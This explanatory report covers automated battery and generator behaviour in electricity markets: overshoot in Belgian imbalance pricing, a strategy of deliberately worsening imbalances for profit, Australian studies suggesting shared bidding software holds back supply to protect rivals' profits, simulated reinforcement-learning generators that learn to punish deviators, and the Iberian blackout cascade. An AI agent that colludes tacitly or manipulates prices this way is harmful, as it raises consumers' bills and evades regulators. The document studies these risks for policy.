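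The researchers compared three ways of calculating that price. Belgium's current formula has a neutral zone, where the price is halfway between the cheapest upward and downward reserve bids. It applies while the average imbalance since the start of the quarter-hour is less than 25 MW in either direction. In a larger shortage, the price is the higher of the average price of the automatic reserves and the price of the most expensive manual bid. If the neutral-zone price is €80 and reserves cost €200, the price jumps by €120 when the shortage grows from 24 to 26 MW.

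The other two formulas were candidates that Elia had proposed. One smooths the jump by giving the neutral price a weight of

$$w = e^{-(I/25)^4}$$

where *I* is the imbalance in megawatts, and giving the rest of the weight to the reserve price. In the same example, the price rises only from €149 to €163. The other candidate weights each type of reserve by the amount used. If Elia uses 90 MW of automatic reserves at €120 and 10 MW of manual reserves at €400, the current formula produces a price of €400 and the weighted average €148.

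Adding 200 MW of batteries lowered balancing costs by about 12.5%. These costs include Elia's spending on reserves and payments between Elia and the added batteries. With more capacity, costs rose again, and from about 450 MW they were higher than with no added batteries. Overshoot caused the entire increase, because Elia had to use reserves to undo the batteries' response.

Profits per megawatt fell steeply as the first batteries joined and more slowly after about 200 MW, but the batteries still made money at 450 MW and above. This is the most worrying result, because an owner who looks only at profit has no reason to stop when the fleet as a whole begins to do harm. From 100 MW upwards, the most cautious batteries earned more than the moderately cautious ones, perhaps because they responded only to large imbalances, when overshoot was less likely. In a separate run in which 60% of the capacity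 ignored risk, costs rose much more steeply.

The choice of price formula mattered less than the number of batteries. The current and smoothed formulas produced more extreme prices, so the batteries responded more strongly, which saved money when there were few of them. From 300 MW of batteries upward, the weighted average was cheapest because it caused less overshoot.

The 450 MW figure is not a safety limit for today's grid, because it is in addition to the implicit balancing already taking place in 2023, and the simulation leaves out the reserves that Belgium has since begun to share with other countries. The simulation also assumes that owners keep using simple thresholds as their profits shrink. Better software might predict the overshoot and limit its response, and Bruninx and colleagues suggest that Elia encourage this.

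### Why 15-minute averages hide the swings

As the simulated fleet grew, the minute-by-minute imbalances became noticeably larger, but the 15-minute averages hardly changed because surpluses in some minutes cancelled out shortages in others. In the two-minute example, the imbalance over the first quarter-hour averages −83 MW, although the grid is always at least 100 MW out of balance.

Payments are based on the same averages. During that quarter-hour, a 10 MW battery discharges for seven minutes and charges for six. It moves about 2.2 MWh in total, but its owner has a net surplus of only 0.17 MWh. The imbalance price therefore barely affects the owner, even though the grid operator has to balance every swing within the quarter-hour.

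With the current and smoothed formulas, the gap between the live price and the final price also varied more as more batteries responded, probably because overshoot forced Elia to use expensive reserves. An owner can reduce this uncertainty by waiting until near the end of the settlement period, when the final price is easier to predict. For example, a battery can deliver 1 MWh in a quarter-hour by running at 4 MW throughout or at 20 MW for the last three minutes, and it earns the same either way. Tolstrup and colleagues warn that if many batteries wait, they could together cause a large deviation within the quarter-hour.

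### Making a shortage worse to profit from it

The overshoot in these examples is accidental, but a battery owner could also disturb the balance deliberately. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) uses Belgian and Dutch data from 2023 to study how a 10 MW battery could briefly worsen the imbalance to move the price in the owner's favour. Unlike bidding to raise prices, this strategy works through the battery's physical output.

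Suppose the grid is short for a whole quarter-hour and the highest reserve price in any four-second interval sets the imbalance price, broadly as in the Netherlands. At €150 per MWh, a 10 MW battery that discharges throughout earns €375. If it charges for the first three minutes instead, the operator may need a reserve that costs €300 per MWh. The battery then discharges for the other 12 minutes, and its net discharge of 1.5 MWh earns €450. It has also used less of its stored energy, and everyone who is short pays double.

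The study assumed perfect foresight, so it shows that the pricing rules can reward this behaviour, but it doesn't show that a real battery could do it reliably or that any has. A real owner would have to guess when a few extra megawatts would bring a much more expensive reserve into use. Even so, Elia has warned that sudden price jumps could encourage owners of fast equipment to worsen an imbalance early in a settlement period and correct it later.

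Shorter settlement periods would make the strategy less attractive. In the example, five-minute periods would leave the battery with a small shortage in the first period, for which it would pay €50 at the price it had just raised. If the price then returned to €150, it would earn €250 in the other two periods. Its total would be €200, less than the €375 it could have earned without manipulating the price. Eurelectric (2026), the European electricity industry's association, would oppose shortening the 15-minute period in the current revision of EU balancing rules.

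Averaging reserve prices also helps because it reduces the influence of brief peaks. Belgium has averaged prices for automatic reserves since November 2024, although the most expensive manual bid can still set the price.

### How Elia is trying to prevent overshoot

Elia found that in 8% of quarter-hours in 2023, the imbalance price did not properly reflect average conditions on the grid. It wants a price strong enough to attract help during a real shortage without making fast equipment respond to every brief fluctuation. These aims are hard to combine because a grid that is balanced on average over a quarter-hour may still be short of power for the first few minutes, and the live price will then encourage batteries to discharge. Elia therefore plans to publish a forecast of the final price alongside the live one. In a trial in autumn 2024, it released the forecast two minutes before each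 quarter-hour began.

Elia's April 2025 plan for testing new formulas includes bots that each use reinforcement learning to control equipment similar to a fast battery. Each bot receives the grid's imbalance every minute, with a two-minute delay, and decides how far to deviate from its schedule. The bots can't communicate. At the end of each quarter-hour, a bot's reward is the imbalance price multiplied by its average deviation. Elia counts the swings within each quarter-hour and checks whether the bots reduce the overall imbalance.

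This test could reveal problems that the Bruninx simulation could not, because its bots can discover new strategies. They might learn to hold back when overshoot is likely, or to worsen an imbalance for profit. But they respond only to the imbalance, without a live price, and Elia acknowledges that real companies may not behave so rationally. Elia asked market participants whether the test was worth continuing and suggested a session where they could play against the bots.

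Neither candidate formula solved the problem. Based on tests and its own judgement, Elia gave the smoothed formula a poor score for preventing swings, because even a gradual change near the neutral zone can trigger them. The weighted average adapts better to changes in how Elia uses its reserves, but it is harder to publish accurately in real time and might reward companies for making an imbalance worse. Elia left the decision open and planned to make a proposal in 2026.

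Elia would also like large batteries to provide automatic reserves, so that it can control their response directly. Tolstrup and colleagues report that plants above 25 MW must already offer all their flexibility to Elia, while smaller ones can choose implicit balancing. They add that Elia was also considering ramp limits, which restrict how fast batteries may change their output.

The earlier example shows why such a limit could work. Suppose the 250 MW of batteries can change their combined output by no more than 25 MW a minute. They begin to discharge at minute 2 and eliminate the shortage at minute 6. The published price does not reflect this until minute 8, by which time they have overshot by 50 MW. They then reverse, and the imbalance moves back and forth between +50 and −50 MW, with an average of zero. The overshoot equals the ramp rate multiplied by the delay, so publishing the price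 sooner would now help as well. However, if a 100 MW plant failed suddenly, the batteries would need four minutes to replace its output, which they could do almost at once without the limit.

### What operators have recorded so far

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, describes swings caused by implicit balancing as a risk that developments in its own and neighbouring grids have made clearer. It also documented quarter-hours in 2023 when the imbalance moved back and forth around zero and prices were unexpectedly high. It blamed those prices on the way some reserve bids were linked and on the old price formula, and did not attribute the swings to batteries.

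The risk is likely to grow. By 2025, requests to connect to the Belgian grid were four to six times their 2020 level, and Claeys names batteries and data centres as major reasons. Elia (2026) also expected more installed battery capacity in summer 2026. Many of these batteries will probably provide reserves, so the capacity that could overshoot is smaller than the total.

Implicit balancing may have contributed to unexpected peaks at substations in the Netherlands. Using grid operators' records, *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) describes many such peaks between the second half of 2023 and early 2024. They lasted from a quarter-hour to several hours, and some exceeded the nominal limit. The paper gives three possible causes: reserves that local network operators could not see being used,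 companies' forecast errors or internal adjustments, and many companies helping to balance the grid at once. It does not say how much each contributed.

These were local overloads, which can happen even when the country's grid is in balance. Suppose the Netherlands is short of power, but one region produces more than its substation can send out. If a company there stops charging electric cars to help the national grid, even more electricity has to go through the overloaded substation. Nguyen and colleagues propose removing the reward for implicit balancing only in regions where it would add to congestion. In their simulation of part of the Dutch network, this reduced the peaks while companies elsewhere continued to help balance the grid.

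Dutch pricing rules already discourage some kinds of overshoot. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, publishes reserve volumes and prices every minute on its *Balance delta* web page, with a delay of a few minutes. If TenneT has to correct the balance in both directions during a settlement period and keeps switching between them, it can apply two prices. A company with a shortage might then pay €250 per MWh while one with a surplus receives only €20, so batteries that turned a shortage into a surplus could lose most of their reward.

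Sweden has less scope for this kind of feedback loop because it does not publish live imbalance prices, and companies instead get an estimate up to 30 minutes after delivery. Prices have still become much more erratic since an automated market for manual reserves opened in March 2025. The standard deviation of imbalance prices rose from €54 to €147, and the lowest price fell from about −€1,000 to −€10,000. Tolstrup and colleagues attribute these swings to the new market design, a shortage of reserve bids in southern Sweden and the need to correct more imbalances locally. The swings are not evidence that batteries have overshot. A Swedish government inquiry has proposed publishing market information closer to real time, which would help smaller companies respond but would also make overshoot possible.

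### Sudden changes between settlement periods

Programs can also unbalance the grid by following their schedules. Electricity contracts cover fixed periods, and a power plant or battery may change its output sharply when a new period begins. Customers' demand usually changes more gradually.

Suppose demand falls steadily by 4 gigawatts an hour during the evening. If power plants follow hourly schedules based on average demand, they produce 2 gigawatts too much just before 22:00 and 2 gigawatts too little just after. The grid's frequency rises and then drops. With quarter-hour schedules, the error at each schedule change is only 0.5 gigawatts. Europe's move to 15-minute day-ahead prices in 2025 should therefore make these jumps smaller, although schedules also change more often.

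*35rd SO ESC Minutes*, the record of a meeting between European grid operators and industry representatives, reports that the largest recent drops in frequency reached about 0.125 Hz. Deviations were most common around 22:00, which the operators attributed to market-driven changes in output. A 0.125 Hz drop activates more than 60% of the containment reserve, but the recent drops caused no operational emergency. The operators consider deviations within 0.05 Hz normal and said that the system can handle up to 0.2 Hz.

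Luca Guenzi of the turbine manufacturers' association EU Turbines objected to calling such deviations normal, because they affect large power plants and could get worse as the grid loses spinning mass. Batteries could make the jumps larger if many switch in the same second. The minutes do not record how much batteries or their software contribute now.

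## Do bidding algorithms keep electricity prices high?

Unlike the batteries in the Belgian simulation, which responded to a price, batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market increasingly set the price. *‘One market into many’* (Heynes, 2026) reports that their bids determined the wholesale price 16.3% of the time in 2025, up from around 1% in 2021. Software writes most of these bids, and competing owners often rent it from the same supplier. The first study to test the effect on real electricity bids finds that batteries with the same software hold back power in the evening when selling it would reduce one another's profits. The estimated cost of this is small, and batteries overall have helped make evening electricity cheaper.

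### Two products run most of the batteries

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines 52 large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Australia publishes every bid but not the name of the program that produced it, so Eschenbaum, an economist at the consultancy Swiss Economics, worked out the software suppliers from investor filings, owners' public statements and hardware that comes bundled with particular software. This identified the supplier for 42 of the batteries. Tesla Autobidder runs 14 and Fluence Mosaic runs 10, which together make up two-thirds of the capacity whose supplier is known.

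Each region has its own price, so regional shares matter more than national ones. Fluence runs 63% of this capacity in New South Wales, while Tesla runs 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria. South Australia is more varied, with seven suppliers for nine batteries. Battery ownership data alone would not show most of this. In Queensland and Victoria, concentration by software supplier is more than twice as high as concentration by owner.

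### Bids that move together

Eschenbaum measured how high each battery's offers were in its ten price bands and when they changed, then correlated these measures between pairs of batteries within each day.

| Pair of batteries | Bid levels, before and after July 2025 | Timing of changes, before and after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same supplier, same region | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| Same supplier, different regions | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.25 |
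| Different suppliers, same region | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Different suppliers, different regions | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.05, 0.04 |

On 1 July 2025 the market operator, AEMO, began publishing how full each region's batteries had been in the last five-minute interval, and how full each battery had been the day before. Until then, rivals had to infer this from prices and output.

The timing of bid changes is the clearest evidence that shared software influences bidding. Batteries with different software suppliers hardly ever changed their bids at the same time, even in the same region. Those with the same supplier often did, and more so after the reform. The evidence from bid levels is weaker. Bid levels for batteries with the same supplier and region moved together no more than before the reform, but the gap between these pairs and all others widened because every other kind of pair moved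 together less. Eschenbaum also had only three months of data from before the reform.

Similar bids don't prove collusion, because programs with the same forecast will save energy for the same hour. The reform also made bids more accurate. In 21.7% of the intervals he sampled from before the reform, Eschenbaum could find a change to a battery's energy bid that would have earned at least a dollar more. After the reform, the figure was 8.8%.

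Synchronised bids can raise consumers' bills even when the average price stays the same. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, having fewer suppliers doesn't change the average price, but it makes prices rise further in a shortage and fall further in a surplus. Suppose consumers use 8,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a quiet hour and 10,000 in a busy one. If the price is A$100 per MWh in both hours, they pay A$1.8 million. If it is A$80 in the quiet hour and A$120 in the busy one, they pay A$1.84 million, because they buy more electricity at the higher price.

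### Re-running the market with one bid changed

Eschenbaum tested whether batteries were passing up profits that their owners should have wanted, to distinguish a shared forecast from shared interests. He first estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth if sold later in the day. Then he took the capacity that had gone unsold because the battery offered it above the market price, and lowered the offer price of 10%, 25% or 50% of it to the market price. He recalculated the whole market using an open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program. The copy reproduced the real price to within five cents in half of all cases, and to within A$20 in more than 97%.

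Suppose a battery is selling 50 MW at A$150/MWh and holding back 10 MW that it could sell later at A$130/MWh. Offering the extra 10 MW now would lower the price to A$148/MWh. Over an hour, the battery would make A$180 more on the extra power than by selling it later, and lose A$100 on the power it was already selling, a net gain of A$80 for its owner. But rivals' batteries that use the same software are selling 200 MW, and they would lose A$400. Holding back is therefore a mistake for this owner, but it leaves the group as a whole A$320 better off.

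The *conduct parameter*, λ, is the weight that a bid appears to give to those rivals' profits. Holding back makes sense if

$$\Delta\Pi_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\Delta\Pi_{\text{rivals}} \le 0$$

where the two terms are the changes in profit that would follow from selling more. In the example, 80 − 400λ must be zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.2. A λ of 0 would mean that only the owner's profit counts, and a λ of 1 that rivals' profits count just as much.

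A single case can give only a minimum for λ, so Eschenbaum looked for the value that best explained 49,481 altered bids from 19 batteries. The bids were for the hours between 16:00 and 22:00, when batteries influence the price most. For both products, the best estimates were between 0.75 and 1, and most were 1.

This result holds only where one supplier's software controls roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity on offer near the market price (about 20% to 60% of installed battery capacity). Below 30%, counting rivals' profits did not help explain the bids, although there was enough data to detect an effect as large as the one found between 30% and 70%. Above 70%, there were too few cases to test because a single owner usually held most of the capacity.

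An estimate of 1 is less conclusive than it sounds. A lower price almost always costs rivals money, so putting more weight on their profits (a higher λ) will almost always explain more of the restraint. The size of that improvement is better evidence. On Eschenbaum's measure, which gives extra weight to large missed profits, counting rivals' profits explains at most about 30% of what owners' own interests leave unexplained, so much of the restraint must have some other cause.

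### Could something else explain the restraint?

Any battery that is selling earns less when the price falls, whoever supplied its software. Eschenbaum therefore repeated the test with 500 placebo groups. In each one, batteries with other software suppliers took the place of the rivals that shared a supplier. These substitutes matched the rivals in number and capacity and were bidding in the same region at the same moment. None of the 500 groups explained the restraint as well as the real group. This also makes it less likely that owners were protecting other power plants that benefit from high prices, since the placebo groups would have captured that motive too.

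Owners might also have costs that Eschenbaum couldn't see, such as extra wear or the terms of a private contract. He calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain the bids as well as λ does, and compared it with a benchmark of A$11 per MWh, the largest shift in his estimates of stored energy's value when he varied the method. For Tesla's software, the required cost was A$16 in one range of market share and A$59 in another, and in two others no cost was high enough. For Fluence's, it was between A$8 and A$28. Eschenbaum concludes that the hidden cost would have to exceed the benchmark in every range, but the lowest Fluence figure is below it, so the evidence about Tesla's software is stronger.

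The test judges bids by prices that nobody knew in advance, so hindsight could also have produced the result. In that case, early bids should show the pattern most strongly, but it was strongest in bids submitted in the last 15 minutes and disappeared in those submitted more than an hour ahead. Eschenbaum also checked the method on batteries that shared an owner, who should count the profits of all of them, and it correctly gave a weight of about 1.

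A shared forecasting error is harder to exclude. If a supplier's program overestimates the price at 20:00, all its batteries will hold back too much at 19:00. The placebo batteries use other software and would not share the error, so they would explain the restraint less well even if no program took rivals' profits into account. Late bids don't rule out such an error, since the value of stored energy depends on prices hours away. But a forecasting error doesn't readily explain why the effect begins abruptly at 30%. Batteries that changed supplier would provide a better test, but Eschenbaum could not observe such changes. His test also measures only how the batteries behaved, so it can't show whether anyone designed the software to produce that behavior.

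### What the restraint costs

The most profitable alternative bid for a single battery would typically have lowered the regional price by A$1.28 per MWh, and by A$2.70 on average. Multiplying these price reductions by the electricity consumers were using at the time gives A$5.5 million a year, of which Eschenbaum attributes A$3.1 million to Tesla's software and A$2.4 million to Fluence's. The market supplies roughly 200 million MWh a year, so the cost is about three Australian cents per MWh.

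Eschenbaum considers this estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time and holds all the others fixed. If every battery stopped holding back, prices would fall further. He also left out six days of sustained extreme prices, when holding back could have been most expensive. But the estimate may also be too high. A battery can still sell at 19:00 the energy it held back at 18:00, which lowers the 19:00 price, and the calculation doesn't subtract that saving.

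The cost could grow with the number of batteries, which made up 46% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025. But it could shrink if new suppliers bring the largest shares below 30%. The evidence so far comes from one market, two products and the evening hours. Eschenbaum found no sign of the same behaviour in the markets for reserves, but there was almost nothing to gain from it there. All 2,804 altered reserve bids together would have changed rivals' profits by less than A$5, compared with A$559,000 for the energy bids.

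### Power plants that learn to punish

Programs may also learn restraint even when they come from different suppliers. In 2023 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin applied this idea to storage, with Tesla Autobidder as their motivating example. According to Eschenbaum, they showed that independent learning programs could make battery decisions that seemed collusive. They argued that this might happen because the programs explore too little while learning, much like the learning error that Dou and colleagues later found among simulated traders.

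In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, published in August, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark went further and looked for punishment. Their simulation has four generators on a network with seven connection points, called buses. In each round, a generator's program sets how steeply its asking price rises as it produces more. It then receives its own sales and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. The programs used reinforcement learning for 100,000 rounds.

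The researchers tested 18 settings, combining three levels of demand and three levels of difference in generators' costs, with and without limits on the power lines. The generators could produce 157 MW together and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so without line limits, no single generator was needed to meet demand, and prices were only modestly above the competitive level. With line limits, some customers depended on nearby generators and prices rose much further, especially when demand was high and generators' costs were similar.

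A generator that customers can't do without can charge high prices without any collusion. To distinguish this market power from collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three tests to three of the more suspicious settings. First, they ran the usual forced-deviation test, making one generator bid for the highest immediate profit. They then retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits, which should make collusion harder. In the last test, the generators took turns switching to their most profitable bid. If they had been colluding, the first to switch should gain, but profits should end up lower once all of them had responded.

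| Setting (all with line limits) | Response to a deviation | With little memory or foresight | When generators took turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals punished it | No punishment | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals punished it | No punishment | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
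| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | No punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the first two settings are consistent with tacit collusion and that network limits explain the high prices in the third. They could not have distinguished between these explanations using prices alone.

The second test supports this conclusion less firmly than the other two. The researchers expected short-sighted programs to bid lower, but the programs often didn't. The researchers still counted the test as supportive because the punishment disappeared, which suggests that the original programs had been using their memory to enforce high prices. But the test also suggests that much of the price increase would have remained without collusion.

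The simulation made collusion easier to learn in two ways. Demand and costs never changed, so a rival's deviation was easy to notice, and the part of each program that judged its decisions during training could use information about the whole market, including the other generators. Competing companies probably wouldn't train their software this way, but a shared supplier might be able to. The results don't confirm Eschenbaum's, because he did not test for punishment, and batteries with shared software could hold back without it.

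### Batteries have still made evenings cheaper

Battery capacity in the Australian market grew from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts during 2025. The Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) attributes part of that year's fall in evening prices to new batteries that offered power at moderate prices. Prices kept falling in 2026. AEMO's *How Australia's energy markets are evolving* reports that average wholesale prices in the second quarter were 47% lower than a year earlier. South Australia's average fell from A$124 to A$76 in the third quarter, according to AER's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends*. Higher renewable output also contributed to these falls.

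This is compatible with Eschenbaum's result, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. If new batteries lower an evening price from A$200 to A$150, consumers benefit, even if more competitive bidding would have lowered it to A$148. In a theoretical study described by Columbia Business School, Omar Besbes, Santiago Balseiro and colleagues similarly found that private batteries reduce the cost of running a grid almost as much as centrally planned batteries could, even when the owners use their size to influence prices.

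Batteries also buy electricity, so adding more of them can raise midday prices. Leitch (2026), in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, describes 30 days of spring in which midday prices rose from around zero to between A$25 and A$30, more than offsetting the fall in the evening peak. That is bad for consumers, but it isn't a sign of collusion, because battery owners who colluded on purchases would try to keep midday prices low.

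### Charging at the highest price allowed

Some strange bids may simply be mistakes. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia twice reached the legal maximum of A$20,300 per MWh. *'Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time'* (Heynes, 2026) reports that Mannum, one of the region's 15 large batteries, earned an estimated A$151,740, while another, Templers, lost A$35,410. Templers and a battery at Lake Bonney were recorded as charging at the maximum price, when they could have been selling. The article gives a charging rate of 95 MW in one place and averages of 1.4 and 3.5 MW in another, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

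Sahand Karimi, who runs the rival software company OptiGrid, offered several explanations. A program that forecasts an even better opportunity later may bid to charge at almost any price, and then have to buy when the price unexpectedly jumps. A battery may also still be slowing down after an earlier instruction to charge. Other possible reasons are an order from the market operator or the needs of the equipment. Nobody has established which of these applied. The very different results show that the region's batteries were not all following the same plan, which is to be expected in the region with the most varied software.

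### How suppliers and regulators respond

Neither Tesla nor Fluence appears to have replied publicly to Eschenbaum's study. But Fluence (2026) had already said in a January submission to the Australian government that algorithmic collusion was not occurring in the market and was unlikely to occur. It said that Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, then calculates bids within limits that the battery's owner sets. It contrasted this with reinforcement learning, which it considers impractical for batteries because such programs can't reliably obey physical limits. If this is accurate, Mosaic is unlikely to have learned to punish rivals. But a shared forecast or the way Mosaic calculates bids could still produce the restraint that Eschenbaum measured.

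The two also disagree about who controls the bids. Eschenbaum argues that the calculations are so complex that owners rarely change the result. Fluence counters that traders often add their own limits or write bids by hand. As evidence, it points to several days of very high prices in June 2025, when many batteries changed their bids less often than usual and kept to narrower price ranges. But Eschenbaum excluded the most extreme days of that month, so this is weak evidence about the ordinary evenings he studied.

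Before the study appeared, Declan Kelly argued in WattClarity that collusion would be hard to sustain because battery owners have different aims and any one of them could profit by breaking away. The missed profits that Eschenbaum found are this kind of opportunity. An owner who can't re-run the market may never notice them, but a competing software supplier would have good reason to point them out.

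In July 2024, before there was any evidence from real bids, staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, set out their concerns in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. Electricity is the same whoever supplies it, most customers can't easily use less when it becomes expensive, and generators now bid against each other in 288 auctions a day. Some software companies analyse public network data so well that a generator can practically see how much its rivals are due to produce for the rest of the day. To raise prices, each generator would have to move only a little capacity into a higher price band, so it would lose little if the others didn't follow. However, many generators have already sold much of their output at fixed prices, so they would gain less from higher prices.

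The staff advised against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. A year later, AEMO began publishing batteries' charge levels. The staff paper became public only in September 2025 (WattClarity, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*, 2025). Eschenbaum's results partly support the staff's warning, but withholding the data again would make it harder for battery operators to save energy for when it is needed most.

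In its August 2026 report, AER, which enforces the rules, found no sustained market power and considered most bidding consistent with market conditions. But it warned that automated bidding brings risks of manipulation and collusion, and that the volume of data makes them hard to monitor. Companies changed their bids 5.4 million times in 2020 and 73 million times in 2025, or about 200,000 times a day. AER plans to look more closely at how companies bid their whole portfolios of plants. That should help it detect an owner that coordinates its batteries, but it could miss coordination between separate owners that rent the same software.

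In its *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper*, the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, asks the regulator to monitor AI bidding for implicit collusion and to seek stronger powers against market manipulation. It is unclear whether competition law would apply to such collusion. The Commission's staff note that no clear legal precedent exists, and they cite a 2021 article by the legal scholar Chan, who argues that Australian law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market.

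## How do automatic controls turn a local fault into a blackout?

Unlike bidding software, which responds to prices, many automatic controls on a grid respond only to physical conditions. A protective relay, for example, measures voltage, current or frequency and disconnects equipment when the reading crosses a limit. This protects the equipment but can make conditions worse for everything still connected. On 28 April 2025 a cascade of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds. AI and trading bots did not cause the blackout. Customers' equipment can disconnect in the same way. In July 2026 data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 3,800 MW.

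### Why a disconnection can raise the voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and equipment tolerates only small departures from its nominal voltage. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so grid operators have to control it locally.

Automatic controls turn a local fault into a blackout mainly through their effect on reactive power, which is measured in megavars (Mvar). *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains reactive power as energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A coil stores energy in a magnetic field and returns it twice in every cycle of alternating current. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, but it stores energy while the coil returns it. Engineers say that coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce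 it. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage.

A power line behaves like both at once. Its net production of reactive power is roughly

$$Q = aV^2 - bI^2$$

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *a* and *b* depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar and, at full current, absorbs 80. It then absorbs 20 Mvar overall. If the current halves, it absorbs only 20 of the 60 Mvar it produces, and the other 40 push up the voltage around it. A power plant that disconnects can therefore raise the voltage simply by leaving the lines emptier. If the plant was also absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further.

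Suppose the voltage in a region has reached 425 kV, and each solar plant that disconnects raises it by 2.5 kV. Five plants have relays set to disconnect them at 425, 427, 429, 431 and 433 kV. The first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to 427.5 kV, which disconnects the second, and so on until all five have disconnected. If the settings were 4 kV apart, the cascade would stop after one plant, because 427.5 kV is below the second plant's limit of 429 kV. If all five had the same setting, they would disconnect at the same time.

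### Spain's grid before 12:32

The official investigation of the blackout is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators.

The day was mild and sunny, and wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity. Only ten or eleven conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power to steady the voltage, the fewest of any day that year. According to *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026), one station had been reported unavailable the evening before, and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided not to replace it. Few of the remaining stations were in the south-west, where much of the solar capacity is.

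Wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage, but Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, which means a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW will absorb only 10 Mvar if its output falls to 50 MW. Red Eléctrica could ask for a different ratio, but it did so by email and allowed several days for the change. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW adjust to the grid operator's settings in real time.

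At 12:03 the grid began to oscillate. In an oscillation, some generators' rotors speed up slightly while others slow down, and power surges back and forth between them. The first oscillation lasted about five minutes at 0.63 cycles a second and stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal. Investigators traced it to the controls of the power electronics that connect renewable plants in one part of southern Spain to the grid. In a second, slower oscillation from 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators sped up while those in eastern Europe slowed down, and then the reverse. Operators already knew this pattern.

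The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by reconnecting lines that had been out of service and reducing exports from Spain to France. Red Eléctrica also disconnected some of its reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. These steps worked, but they all tended to raise the voltage, since less power flowed over more lines with fewer reactors connected. At 12:32 the main grid was still below 420 kV, well within Spanish limits.

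EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions by Red Eléctrica's staff that morning that affected voltage control. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's reconstruction, which includes these steps:

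| Time | Event | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | About 500 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | 208 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | About 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
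| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The lines to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The first 500 MW of lost output came from plants that mostly stayed connected. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and that absorption stopped instantly. The losses near Badajoz came nineteen seconds later, but the next group disconnected only about a second after that.

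Spanish plants had to stay connected as long as the 400 kV grid was at or below 435 kV. The grid stayed below that level until 12:33:18, but plants were already disconnecting. Some relays had limits below the legal minimum, and some acted immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Others measured the voltage on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where it could be too high even though the main grid was within its limits. For example, if a transformer turns 400 kV into 232 kV, 425 kV on the main grid becomes 246.5 kV, which is above the 245 kV limit for the lower-voltage network. Transformers can change this ratio, but their mechanical switches are too slow to follow a sudden rise.

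Shared equipment also made the steps larger. Morão describes private networks that connect dozens of plants with different owners to the main grid at a single point. One relay at that point can disconnect all of them, even if each plant's own relay is set suitably. The Granada, Badajoz and Seville losses all began in such shared equipment.

By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW of generation and the frequency was about to fall. Automatic load shedding then cut off blocks of customers, as it should when supply runs short. But those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and keeping the lines loaded, so disconnecting it raised the voltage again. Bialek notes that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding. The direct-current link made the shortage worse, because during the oscillations operators had set it to export a constant amount of power from Spain,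 and it kept doing so until the end.

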